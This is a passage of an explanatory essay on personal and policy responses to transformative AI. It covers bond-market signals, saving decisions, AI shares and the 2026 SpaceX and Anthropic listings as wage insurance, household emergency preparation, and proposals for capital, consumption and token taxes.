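Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a 2023 forum post, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or the markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% that May.

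Rates are higher now. US government bonds that protect investors against inflation paid 2.95% above inflation over ten years, according to Lange (2026), in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*. Suppose the rate would be 2% if nobody expected anything unusual from AI. A promise of one dollar in ten years would then be worth 82 cents today. If growth jumped to 30% after five years, an extra dollar would matter so little to people by the end that the promise would be worth only 23 cents. At 2.95% it costs 75 cents, which is what investors would pay if they gave the explosive future a 12% chance:

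(0.88 × 82) + (0.12 × 23) ≈ 75

A 9% chance of extinction within the decade would have the same effect. A 50% chance of explosive growth would raise the rate to almost 7%, so by this reasoning investors as a group don't believe the AI Futures Project's dates. But the 12% depends entirely on the guess about the ordinary rate. If the ordinary rate is already 2.95%, the implied chance is zero.

The rise could have a less dramatic explanation. Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of it has been in real rates, not expected inflation, which fits the AI explanation but also others. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that in three models, much of it comes from investors expecting higher short-term rates. Central banks strongly influence short-term rates, and the data-centre borrowing that worries Krugman could push them up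 without anyone expecting 30% growth.

News about AI has even tended to push rates the other way. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term bond yields fell around them, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The theory of Chow and colleagues would imply, oddly, that progress in AI made investors expect slower growth or less chance of an extreme outcome.

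There may be better explanations. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth from AI would help the government pay its debts, which makes its bonds safer and lets it borrow more cheaply. Maresca offers another in a second paper, which drops the assumption that households are identical (the abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls almost to zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, AI moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets, and the people left to buy safe bonds expect to be poorer.

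Maresca's two models give opposite predictions for interest rates, and the second seems closer to how bonds have behaved so far. A worker who waits for rates to soar before preparing might lose their wage first. The second model also implies that safe bonds would earn almost nothing during a boom, which would hurt cautious savers.

### Todd's advice and Mowshowitz's

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is the best-known advocate of saving more. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), he recommends building up substantial savings in case wages collapse. He thinks long-term fixed-rate debt might also pay off in a boom, and he advises doing early anything that may become harder later, such as advancing a career or moving country. He chose steps that should still be useful if AGI takes a long time.

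Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) advises people who fear that AI will kill everyone, a fear he largely shares, to keep a normal future workable because nothing much may happen. He tells them that "Normal Life is Worth Living" and that they should still save for retirement, to most but not all of the usual extent. He gives the example of RAND Corporation employees who planned for a nuclear war that never came, and who supposedly didn't pay into their pensions because they didn't expect to need them.

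One of his reasons is that people who spend as though they won't need the money later enjoy it for a few weeks or months and then begin to dread the bills. He also points out that retirement savings can be withdrawn early. An American who withdraws $10,000 early typically pays a $1,000 penalty as well as income tax, but after several years the account's tax advantages can outweigh the penalty.

He and Todd disagree more clearly about debt. Mowshowitz would avoid it except for a mortgage. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 has to start preparing now to repay it, so the loan gives them little freedom to spend, unless they don't intend to repay it, in which case they are in serious trouble if 2033 turns out to be an ordinary year. A fixed-rate loan becomes a bargain if interest rates soar, but Maresca's second model is a reason not to count on that.

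Todd and Mowshowitz are fairly close on saving itself. Todd wants people to save more than usual and Mowshowitz slightly less, though Mowshowitz agrees that starting with capital will be very important in some futures. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* adds some reasons to save less: the benefit of spending today is certain, governments may limit what capital can buy, and once goods are abundant people may run short of time before they run short of money. The last reason is convincing for someone living in plenty, but not for someone who has lost a wage and still has to pay the rent.

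### One saver, four possible futures

Suppose a worker is deciding whether to save an extra $10,000 for ten years or spend it now. The worker already saves enough for a normal life, so if AI changes little, the extra money is worth about the same either way. As before, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as well off. The savings grow at 2.95% a year to $13,400, but by then the worker is a third better off, so each dollar is worth less. In the two futures where AI transforms the economy and people survive, the savings earn 5% a year and the worker can still collect them.

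| Future | Probability | Savings after ten years | Living standard without them | Worth, in today's spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | nothing | none | $0 |
| Shared plenty | 30% | $16,300 | ten times today's | $1,600 |
| Unequal property | 20% | $16,300 | half of today's | $32,600 |
| Little change | 40% | $13,400 | a third above today's | $10,000 |

The probabilities are invented. Weighting each value by its probability gives about $11,000, so saving is slightly better than spending. More than half of that total comes from the unequal future, which has only a one-in-five chance.

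If probability shifts from the unequal future to plenty, saving more stops being the better choice once the unequal future falls below about 17%. The same happens if probability shifts from little change to extinction and extinction rises above 20%. But if all three AI futures become half as likely and little change takes up the rest, saving more is still better, by about $500 instead of $1,000. The date of AI's arrival therefore matters less here than which kind of AI future is most likely, and two people who disagree by twenty years about the date could still sensibly save the same amount.

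A simpler rule would cut retirement saving by the chance that AI arrives first. Under it, the worker in this example would save only 40% of the usual amount, because the rule assumes that money is useless in every AI future.

A higher return makes a large difference. At 20% a year, saving more is the better choice if the unequal future has at least about a 2.5% chance, with the chance of plenty adjusted so that the total stays at 100%.

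The worker's other resources matter just as much. Someone with a secure pension or a large portfolio might live as well in the unequal future as they do today. The extra savings would then be worth only $16,300 in that future, the total would drop to about $7,700, and spending the money would be better. For a worker whose living standard would fall to a quarter of today's, the total is about $17,500.

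## Buying AI shares or joining an AI company as insurance against lost wages

The worker in that example earned the same 5% whether AI led to widely shared wealth or an unequal world. Someone who fears losing a wage would do better with an investment that pays most in the bad case, as fire insurance pays when the house burns down. Shares in AI companies are an obvious candidate, because the technology that replaced the worker would probably raise those companies' profits. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) works out what such insurance would cost if many people wanted it. Andrew Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper doesn't represent the board's views.

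### What the shares would pay, and when

In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in what AI can produce, and it has the same small chance of happening every year. Total output rises by 50%, but the share that goes to an ordinary household halves. Its spending changes by a factor of

1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

so the household has to live on 25% less in a richer economy. The gains go to the people who own private AI companies.

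Before the jump, listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends. Afterwards they pay 32%, and total dividends have grown by half along with the economy:

growth in AI dividends = 1.5 × 0.32 ÷ 0.15 = 3.2-fold

growth in other dividends = 1.5 × 0.68 ÷ 0.85 = 1.2-fold

An AI share therefore pays more than three times as much when its owner is short of money, and people will pay extra for that. How much extra depends on how badly they would miss the lost spending. In the model, investors are strongly averse to loss. After a 25% fall in spending, one more dollar is worth (1 ÷ 0.75)^4, or about three times, what it was worth before, so they value a payment in that world as though it were about three times as likely. Under the milder assumption in the saver's example above, the extra dollar would be worth only a third more after the same fall, and AI shares would be cheaper.

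In the model, if the jump has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 10.4 times their yearly dividend and other shares cost 9.8 times theirs. At a 1% chance, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividend and other shares cost 13.3 times theirs. Prices are lower if the jump might also kill everyone, because nobody would be left to use the dividends. If the yearly chance of a jump is still 1% but the jump has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, AI shares cost 20.5 times their dividend instead of 26.5.

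It is much less clear that investors buy AI shares for this reason. The paper's main evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. Fast-growing profits could explain that just as well.

### A paper that AI agents mostly wrote

Chen wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the rest, including the proofs, the code and the text. He chose the best of five drafts, let the agents revise it and corrected a few errors by hand. In a preface he wrote himself, he says the paper's third proposition is wrong as stated.

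That proposition is about whether people who can't insure themselves would try to stop AI, even when society as a whole stood to gain. One problem is that the paper gives every level of spending a negative score and extinction a score of zero, so extinction ranks above any kind of survival. Chen says the result holds if one leaves extinction out. The idea behind it is plausible. In the paper's example, a very cautious household would give up 1% of its spending forever to stop AI. If people survived the jump, the household would have a 70% chance of more than doubling its spending and a 30% chance of losing a quarter of it, but it worries more about the loss.

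The share prices above don't depend on this proposition, and they follow correctly from the model's formulas.

### How many shares a household would need

After the 25% fall, a household that spends $60,000 a year would have $15,000 less to spend. That fall already takes into account income from the shares an ordinary household owns, so the household would need extra shares to replace the $15,000. AI shares that pay about $4,700 a year now would pay $15,000 after the jump. A fund that owned the whole stock market would have to pay $10,000 a year now, because its dividends would grow by only half.

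| Yearly chance of the jump | Cost of enough AI shares | Cost of enough of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $49,000 | $99,000 |
| 0.5% | $73,000 | $118,000 |
| 1% | $124,000 | $153,000 |

When investors think the jump is unlikely, AI shares give the same protection as the whole-market fund for half the money. Once investors take the possibility seriously, the fund costs only 23% more. The fund also pays more than twice as much in dividends as long as the jump doesn't happen. So AI shares are cheap insurance mainly for someone who thinks the jump is far more likely than other investors do, and who turns out to be right.

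The buyer pays for this protection through lower returns in ordinary years. With a 1% chance of a jump, the model's AI shares earn 5.8% in a year without one, and other shares earn 9.7%. After ten such years, $10,000 grows to $17,700 in AI shares and $25,200 in other shares. Both returns are too high to use as forecasts, but the gap between them shows the cost of the insurance.

Few of the people who need this insurance could buy it. The average household in the poorer half of the US has $5,500 of stock. The average household in the next 40% has roughly $125,000 of stock outside its retirement accounts. At a 0.5% chance, it would have to switch about $153,000 into AI shares, because it would give up the income from whatever it sold. Families in the top tenth, who depend least on wages, could easily switch that much.

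Real shares also cost far more than those in the model. American companies have recently traded at about 80 times their dividends, and at that price the AI holding would cost $375,000. Many companies also return money by buying back shares, and counting buybacks might lower the cost to around $150,000.

As with saving in Maresca's model, buying AI shares can protect one household but not all households at once. If everyone wants more AI shares than exist, the price rises and the average household is no better protected. The paper also includes a harsher case, in which output grows tenfold but the household's share falls by 95%, so its spending halves. In that case, the formula gives no finite price for the shares. Real households would run out of money first, so the result mostly shows that even expensive shares would fall far short of covering such a loss.

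### The shares the public can't buy

AI shares are incomplete insurance because much of the gain goes to equity that households can't buy, such as founders' stakes, early investors' shares, and companies that don't exist yet. If households could buy all of this equity, they could share fully in the gains, and in the model most of the price difference between AI shares and others would disappear.

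Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. That share covers private companies of every kind, so AI start-ups account for only part of it.

They give two reasons to expect more of this. A modern company's value often lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and that may be worth less once the company describes it publicly. A pension fund or a billionaire can send experts to assess it, but small investors can't, so they offer less for the same share. Companies also list partly to reach a larger pool of money, which would hardly be worth the trouble if a few people owned nearly all the wealth. AI could work against this trend by making companies easier to value, or by making it cheaper to combine many people's small savings into one large investment.

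Ordinary investors own a little restricted equity indirectly. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%. Anyone with an American index fund therefore had a small stake in Anthropic before it listed, bundled with Amazon's and Google's much larger retail and advertising businesses.

### What the SpaceX and Anthropic listings changed

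In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel used xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as an example of an investment that a sultan could buy but an ordinary American couldn't buy through a retirement account. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI two months later and sold shares to the public in June 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November.

The two companies' valuations come from Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, and the sums they raised come from CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX's share prices come from Brown (2026), *SpaceX shares priced at $135 in June's record-breaking IPO*, and Anthropic's low comes from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

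| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price per share | $135 | $83 |
| Value of the company at that price | $1.77 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| Money raised | $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Early high | above $225 | $114.99 |
| Fall below the offer price | by early August | $75.61 on 24 November |

These were the two largest share offerings in history, yet the money raised was about 4% of SpaceX's value and 5% of Anthropic's. Earlier owners kept the rest. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for small investors. That is at most about $16 billion of shares, or 1% of the company.

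Small investors' returns depended on when they bought. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, so people who bought at the open paid a third more than those who received shares in the offering. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, puts the first day's close at just over $97. Five days after the listing, the shares closed at $81.91, 27% below the opening price. They then recovered, and TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* reports a record of $124.17 on 4 December and a drop to $114.44 the same morning. At that price, people who had bought at the open were up 3%, and those who had received shares in the offering were up 38%.

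Early prices can also mislead because most owners aren't yet allowed to sell. Brown warned that the number of tradable SpaceX shares might more than quadruple when one such restriction ended on 6 August.

Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, an index that many funds copy, on 21 December. Retirement savers in those funds will then own its shares without having chosen them. The listing partly solves the problem of access for these savers, but it came after the company's value had already risen enormously. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the offering twenty months later valued it at about 24 times as much. Each old share gained less than that because the company had issued new ones. Another 24-fold rise would make Anthropic worth about $37 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. That isn't impossible if AI ends up doing most of the world's work, but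 it isn't a safe basis for planning.

### Joining early and joining now

The same difference in timing applies to staff. Fore estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held $232 billion of its shares at the offer price, or about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires had $100 million or more. The average may not reflect what a typical employee holds. The seven founders have about $19.9 billion each, and if the $232 billion includes their shares, the average for everyone else is about $17.5 million, which is well below what the early hires have.

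Much of this wealth was still in unsold shares. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, or about $110 billion at the offer price. Split equally among Americans, that would be a one-time payment of roughly $330 each.

Someone who joins now gets shares at close to the current market price. A $1 million grant is a generous part of their pay, but an outsider with $1 million could buy the same shares, and if the company's value doubled, both would have $2 million. An employee who received $1 million of shares at the March 2025 valuation might have ended up with 15 or 20 times as much. That gain came from taking shares when far fewer people believed in the company, so new staff can't get it by working harder.

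The new employee may be in a strong position, since a high salary lets them build up savings quickly. But their wage and their shares depend on the same company. If AI replaces them while Anthropic prospers, the shares would make up for some of the lost wages, but if a competitor wins, they could lose their job just as the shares collapse. Selling shares when the rules allow it and buying a broader mix of investments would reduce that risk, along with some of the possible gain. Hardly anyone faces this choice. Anthropic's staff amount to about one in 30,000 American workers, and an AI company is unlikely to hire the call-centre worker who most needs insurance.

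A person could instead join a young AI company in the hope that it becomes the next Anthropic. Trammell and Patel recommend this kind of gamble to people who care about rank. Element AI, a Montreal company that Yoshua Bengio helped to found in 2016, raised $257 million and was sold in 2020 for about $230 million. When such a company is sold, investors usually get their money back before staff receive anything for their shares.

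Suppose a start-up pays $50,000 a year less than an ordinary employer, so an employee who stays for four years gives up $200,000. If one such company in 50 makes each early employee's shares worth $10 million, the average gain is also $200,000, which covers the lost pay. But 49 employees in 50 lose the $200,000 and gain nothing. Insurance does the opposite, replacing the risk of a large loss with a small, certain one. Joining the start-up would therefore be a bad choice for someone whose main worry is paying the rent after their wage disappears.

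### Index funds or AI shares?

In his reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that a selfish reader buy shares rather than bonds, because a bond pays a fixed sum however fast the economy grows. But he doesn't think AI shares are clearly better than others, and he points to IBM and Yahoo, which didn't get rich from the computer and internet revolutions. IBM's 1981 personal computer set the industry standard, but most of the profit went to Microsoft, which supplied the operating system, and Intel, which supplied the processor. Yahoo was worth more than $100 billion at the start of 2000 and sold its internet business in 2017 for about $4.5 billion.

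Alexander thinks Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for AI, is a good investment for the early stages. But its work is intellectual, so a sufficiently advanced AI could do it, and shareholders would have to switch to physical capital before other investors noticed this. He concludes that an index fund is safer, because if the economy grows by orders of magnitude, an ordinary slice of it will be worth so much that risking it on the wrong companies seems silly.

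Past share returns support him. Hendrik Bessembinder found that the best 4% of listed American companies accounted for all of the stock market's gain over Treasury bills between 1926 and 2016. Most shares did worse than the bills. An index fund is sure to own the few winners that are listed, but someone who picks five AI companies could easily miss them. Even a successful company can be a bad investment if you pay too much for its shares. Cisco, which made much of the equipment behind the internet, survived the crash of 2000 and kept growing, but its shares didn't return to their peak until December 2025.

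AI might also enrich the companies that use it more than those that develop it. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who could move their goods more cheaply, although a technology's developers tend to gain more than the average firm. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. An index fund holds shares in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, but not in companies that stay private, so restricted equity still leaves a gap in the insurance.

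Alexander also considers things that later generations can't make more of, such as land on Earth and genuine antiques. These could become enormously valuable if people spread through the universe, though that would be little help to someone who needs an income in 2040. He is more sceptical about bitcoin. Its supply is capped at 21 million coins, but superintelligent machines that wanted a digital currency would probably invent a better one.

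The fall in AI infrastructure shares in autumn 2026 was a small example of the risk of betting on one industry. Deutscher (2026), in *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*, reports that the shares were still falling on 25 November, although AI itself was improving quickly. The wider market had been weak too, with American share indexes hitting seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed, according to Stan.

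However, AI shares didn't all move together. Anthropic's rose on the day Deutscher describes and reached their record high the following week. Investors in both kinds of company had bet on AI.

Suppose a household had put $124,000 into Anthropic at its opening price, as insurance against AI. Five days later the shares would have been worth about $91,000, a loss of more than a quarter. If one of the household's earners had been laid off that week because the employer was short of orders, the family would have had to live on those shares. AI shares may help with wages lost to successful AI, but for an ordinary layoff a household needs savings that don't depend on the stock market.

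## Disasters that most people survive: what household preparation can do

Savings in a bank are little help when the bank's systems are down. In November 2026, a string of failures in the United States grounded flights, cut off Microsoft email for several days and locked some Chase customers out of their accounts. Rumours spread online that a general blackout would follow. According to *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026), there is no evidence that the outages had a common cause. But capable AI could help people deliberately cause much worse disasters, for instance by engineering a virus or attacking a power grid.

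For a household, the cause of a disaster matters less than what stops working. A long power cut also stops gas boilers, cash machines, card readers and many water pumps, and phone masts soon run out of battery. If only the payment systems fail, shops have food but people without cash can't buy it. In a pandemic everything may keep running, but people risk infection when they go out to use it.

### The "messy middle"

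In *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Norman argues that preparing is worthwhile in a limited range of futures. If AI kills everyone, even a bunker won't help. If life goes on much as before, he sees little point in having prepared. That leaves what he calls "messy middle" scenarios, where things go badly wrong but one household's effort still makes a difference. His best candidates are AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks. He also mentions riots, wars and a rogue AI system that does a lot of damage online before people contain it.

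Nobody knows which of these disasters to expect, so Norman favours cheap steps that would help in many of them. He recommends a reusable respirator, a rubber mask with replaceable filters, for roughly £20 to £40. The P100 filters he suggests stop at least 99.97% of fine particles, but air also leaks in around the edges of the mask. American workplace regulators assume a well-fitted mask of this type cuts the wearer's exposure to about a tenth. The owner therefore has to practise checking the seal, preferably clean-shaven, and other members of the household may need different sizes.

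His next step is better computer security: a password manager, two-factor authentication, automatic updates and backups. Families should also agree to confirm any urgent request for money through a second channel, because AI makes it easier to imitate a relative. Criminals already steal passwords and impersonate people, so this advice is useful even if AI changes very little, and Norman is too quick to dismiss the value of preparation in a normal future.

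He also recommends keeping enough food, water, medicine and batteries for one or two weeks. People with plenty of space and money might store one or two months' worth, though he thinks the benefit of the extra is less clear.

Norman would spend "perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds" on all this and then stop. Extreme measures cost more than most people can afford, and he would rather they put further effort into preventing disasters. The second reason appeals mainly to people who care about benefits to others. The week may also cost more than the supplies if it means losing pay. Median full-time pay in Britain was about £770 a week in 2025, so giving up a week's work at that rate would more than triple the total cost of a £300 kit. The shopping and the passwords would fit into a weekend.

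### Levin's eleven suggestions

John-Clark Levin's *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* depends much more on a forecast. Levin thinks AGI is more likely than not before 2030 and gives it a better than 80% chance before 2037. His only suggestion about disasters is to copy irreplaceable photos and documents to a drive that isn't connected to the internet, in case a cyberattack destroys the originals. Laptops break and people lose phones, so this is good advice in almost any future.

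Several of Levin's other recommendations hardly depend on AGI either. He tells readers to avoid motorcycles and binge drinking, spend time with elderly relatives, make friends, find pleasure in slow activities such as gardening, and become kinder and more trustworthy. He gives AI-related reasons for all of these, for instance that dying early would mean losing far more years if medicine is about to extend life, but the familiar reasons are enough. His warning about privacy assumes only modest progress, since better image recognition could identify people in the background of today's videos even if no machine matched human thought in general.

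The remaining four recommendations depend on his dates being roughly right. He suggests taking the family trip to Italy now, not rushing to have children, since fertility medicine will improve, not treating medical conditions as permanent, and worrying less about one's environmental footprint, since later technology will do more for each dollar.

Some of Levin's suggestions would do much more harm than others if they turned out to be wrong. A family that went to Italy has less money and some good memories, but a woman who waits until 44 for a treatment that doesn't arrive may never have the child she wanted. Norman endorses six of the suggestions, including the trip, and disagrees most with the one about children. He objects because he thinks having children is probably good despite the risks from AI, not because of the medicine.

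### The case against preparing

Some people worried about AI would go much further than Norman. *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it*, a forum post, proposes learning to live without electricity or supply chains. The author hopes this would also convince friends that the worry is sincere, but admits it might make them doubt it, because people associate "preppers" with conspiracy theories.

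A commenter on that post is sceptical about preparing now. They think AI will probably either not be that dangerous or be lethal regardless of what people have stored. If it brought civilisation down slowly, people would have time to prepare once the trouble started. Preparing now would help only in a sudden collapse that people could survive, and the commenter gives that no significant probability.

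Jeff Kaufman reaches a similar view in *Personal AI Planning*. He still saves for retirement and agrees to play at dances more than a year ahead. He reasons that his private choices won't have mattered much if everyone ends up rich or dead, so they matter most in futures where AI is perhaps as important as the internet. He also recommends respirators, which at £30 don't require anyone to rearrange their life. Norman's advice on which model to buy came from him.

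Sceptics of preparation are probably right about an AI that sets out to defeat humanity. They are less convincing about people who misuse AI, because a pandemic or a failed power grid can be terrible for a household without ending civilisation. People who wait for a warning may also find that supplies have run out. In early 2020 the warning reached everyone at about the same time, and masks and hand sanitiser sold out within weeks. Disaster experts advise against panic buying, as Skinner (2026) reports in *Doomsday mistakes to avoid as mass outages hit US*. Buying masks before an emergency avoids the rush and doesn't take them from nurses who need them.

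### What governments advise

Official advice resembles Norman's list but covers less time. The UK government's *Be ready for emergencies* has a three-day checklist that includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking, a torch, a battery or wind-up radio, a power bank, cash, essential medicine and important phone numbers on paper. France, Ireland and the Netherlands also advise people to prepare for three days, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The US emergency agency, FEMA, recommends three days too, with a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day for drinking and sanitation. Sweden recommends a week. By the British standard, three people need 27 litres of drinking water for three days. Two weeks' worth would be 126 litres, which weighs as much as two adults and wouldn't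 fit easily in a small flat.

The British government encourages households to prepare partly to reduce pressure on the emergency services, so that they can reach the people who most need help. A household that looks after itself for three days therefore also helps strangers, a benefit that is missed if it counts only its own gains.

Few British households meet the standard. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 adults. While 37% said they had enough bottled water for three days, only 4% had enough based on the number of litres they reported. A quarter thought they could manage for a day at most without power, gas and water, and 29% said a lack of money stopped them from preparing further.

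### Did preparation help in past disasters?

The evidence is thin and contradictory. *Does Preparedness Matter?* (2021) examined people who lived through Superstorm Sandy, which hit the north-eastern United States in 2012. Having a kit, a plan or a supply of medication didn't reduce the risk of a bad outcome. People with an evacuation plan had 1.4 times the odds of property damage and 2.4 times the odds of not having recovered, compared with people without one. But people who live near the water face a higher risk of damage and so have more reason to make a plan, just as people who are ill have more reason to store medicine. The study therefore doesn't prove that preparation is useless, but it doesn't support the claim that it works.

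Other surveys are more encouraging. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) describes research in Houston after Hurricane Harvey flooded the city in 2017, which found that preparation was one influence on how well households tolerated losing services. A study in Los Angeles County also found that preparation played a significant role. But prepared households may be richer or better connected, and the length of the outage mattered too.

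Evidence on the kits themselves is especially weak. *The Promotion of 'Grab Bags' as a Disaster Risk Reduction Strategy* cites an earlier American review that found little evidence that they are effective. Rumph, Kieszak and colleagues still described such evidence as lacking in *Emergency supply kits and medical self-sufficiency* (2025). A proper trial would be difficult because researchers would have to give kits to randomly chosen households and then wait for a disaster.

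Causes of death are a better guide to what to store. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, more than 90% of residents in Harris County, which includes Houston, lost power and about 65% lost water at some point, according to *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021). State officials counted 246 deaths from the storm. About two-thirds were from cold, which makes blankets and warm clothes more important than tinned food. Another 19 were from carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas that builds up when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors.

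After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households and found that they had gone without electricity for an average of 84 days by the end of the year. Respondents attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. Two weeks of food would not have lasted through an outage that long, and a household kit cannot provide the dialysis that a clinic does. A reserve of regular medicine might have helped some of the people whose care was interrupted.

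Other people can help more than supplies. James Kendra, who directs the Disaster Research Center at the University of Delaware, told Skinner that preparedness goes beyond "artifacts and things". In the British survey, half of respondents had someone nearby they could stay with for a few days, and 20% had nobody to stay with anywhere. In a local power cut, a sister across town with working heating is more useful than any kit, but in a national one her house will be cold too.

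### When a £300 kit pays for itself

A kit is worth buying if its cost is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The chance of a disruption therefore has to be at least

break-even chance = cost of kit ÷ (harm without it × fraction of harm it prevents)

Suppose a household would pay £6,000 to avoid the discomfort and danger of two weeks without power, water and shops. If a £300 kit would prevent half of that harm, worth £3,000, it breaks even when the chance of such a disruption during the kit's life is 300 ÷ 3,000, or 10%. If the supplies last five years, that is about 2.1% a year. This threshold depends heavily on how well the kit works, which the disaster studies don't establish.

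| Harm the kit prevents | Chance needed over five years | Chance needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| £600 | 50% | 12.9% |
| £1,500 | 20% | 4.4% |
| £3,000 | 10% | 2.1% |
| £10,000 | 3% | 0.6% |

The last row could apply to someone who depends on daily medicine. British transport planners value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so supplies that cut a person's chance of dying in the disruption by one in 200 would be worth about £10,000.

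These are the chances that a disruption reaches this particular household. If there is a 20% chance in the next five years of a cyberattack that blacks out half the country for two weeks, the household's own chance of being blacked out is 10%.

Ordinary bad luck doesn't come close to that. Storm Arwen in November 2021 was one of the worst recent storms for British electricity supplies, and it left about 4,000 homes, roughly one in 7,000, without power for more than a week. Even if a storm like that came every year, the average household's yearly chance of such a long power cut would be about 0.014%, far below every row in the table. In the survey, 35% of people thought a local power cut of three days or more was likely within two years, but that measures their worry, not the actual risk. So, despite Norman's rule, the case for buying a two-week kit does depend on a forecast that AI, war or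 something else will make long disruptions much more common than they have been.

The kit is better value than this calculation shows, for two reasons. A national blackout would do more harm than a local one because neighbouring counties couldn't send help. The household can also eat the food before it expires and replace it. If that recovers £150 of the £300, the break-even chance in the £3,000 row falls from 10% to 5%.

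A smaller kit can be justified with much less confidence in any forecast. A household that can't spare £300 could, for very little money, keep a torch and a few clean bottles filled with tap water, and request a repeat prescription a week early.

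## Redistribution and political action: changing the outcome for everyone

People with nothing to save can't do much to prepare for full automation on their own. A government could still provide them with an income by taxing the owners of machines or giving every citizen a share of the machines. The main proposals differ over what to tax and whether people should receive cash or property.

### Taxing fortunes or taxing spending

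A progressive capital tax takes a larger fraction of large fortunes than of small ones. One example would be a yearly tax of 2% on wealth between $1 million and $1 billion, and 10% on anything above that. If wealth earns 20% and every owner spends half the return, a $2 million fortune grows by 9% a year after tax, while a $10 billion fortune grows by less than 1%. Trammell and Patel favour a tax of this kind because it limits how much of the economy a few people can own, as well as how much they receive from it.

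They admit that the tax would damage growth more than such a tax does today. Long-run growth now depends mostly on new technology, but in an economy where machines build machines, it would depend on how much people save. If the return is 20% and the tax lowers saving from 50% to 40% of income, growth drops from 10% to 8% a year, and after 30 years the economy is 42% smaller than it would have been.

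Taxing large inheritances might do less harm. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it would affect their saving less. They would use some of the revenue to top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every baby.

A flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally avoids most of the damage to saving. Suppose the tax adds 25% to the price of everything, and people spend an average of $100,000 each before tax. Everyone then receives $25,000. Someone who spends $10,000 pays $2,500 in tax and gains $22,500 overall, while someone who spends $1 million loses $225,000. With the tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods today. Invested at 20%, it buys $96 worth next year, so the saver can still buy 20% more by waiting. A 25% tax on investment returns would cut that gain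 to 15%.

But owners who reinvest everything pay no consumption tax, so a few people could still end up owning all the machines. Owners could also delay spending until a later government lowered the rate. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose relying mainly on consumption taxes while labour's share of income is falling. They think governments would have to tax capital directly once AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

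### Why a tax on AI use could fade

Many of the proposals made in 2026 would tax AI use, often by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies use to measure how much work their models do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes several. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10% surcharge to help displaced workers, and Amodei suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use.

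A fixed charge per token would quickly become unworkable. Ten cents per million tokens adds 1% to a price of $10 but 200% to a price of five cents, and the writer Dave Friedman points out that prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. Companies also decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Weinberg's percentage surcharge avoids both problems, but like Cuban's charge, it could push customers towards foreign models.

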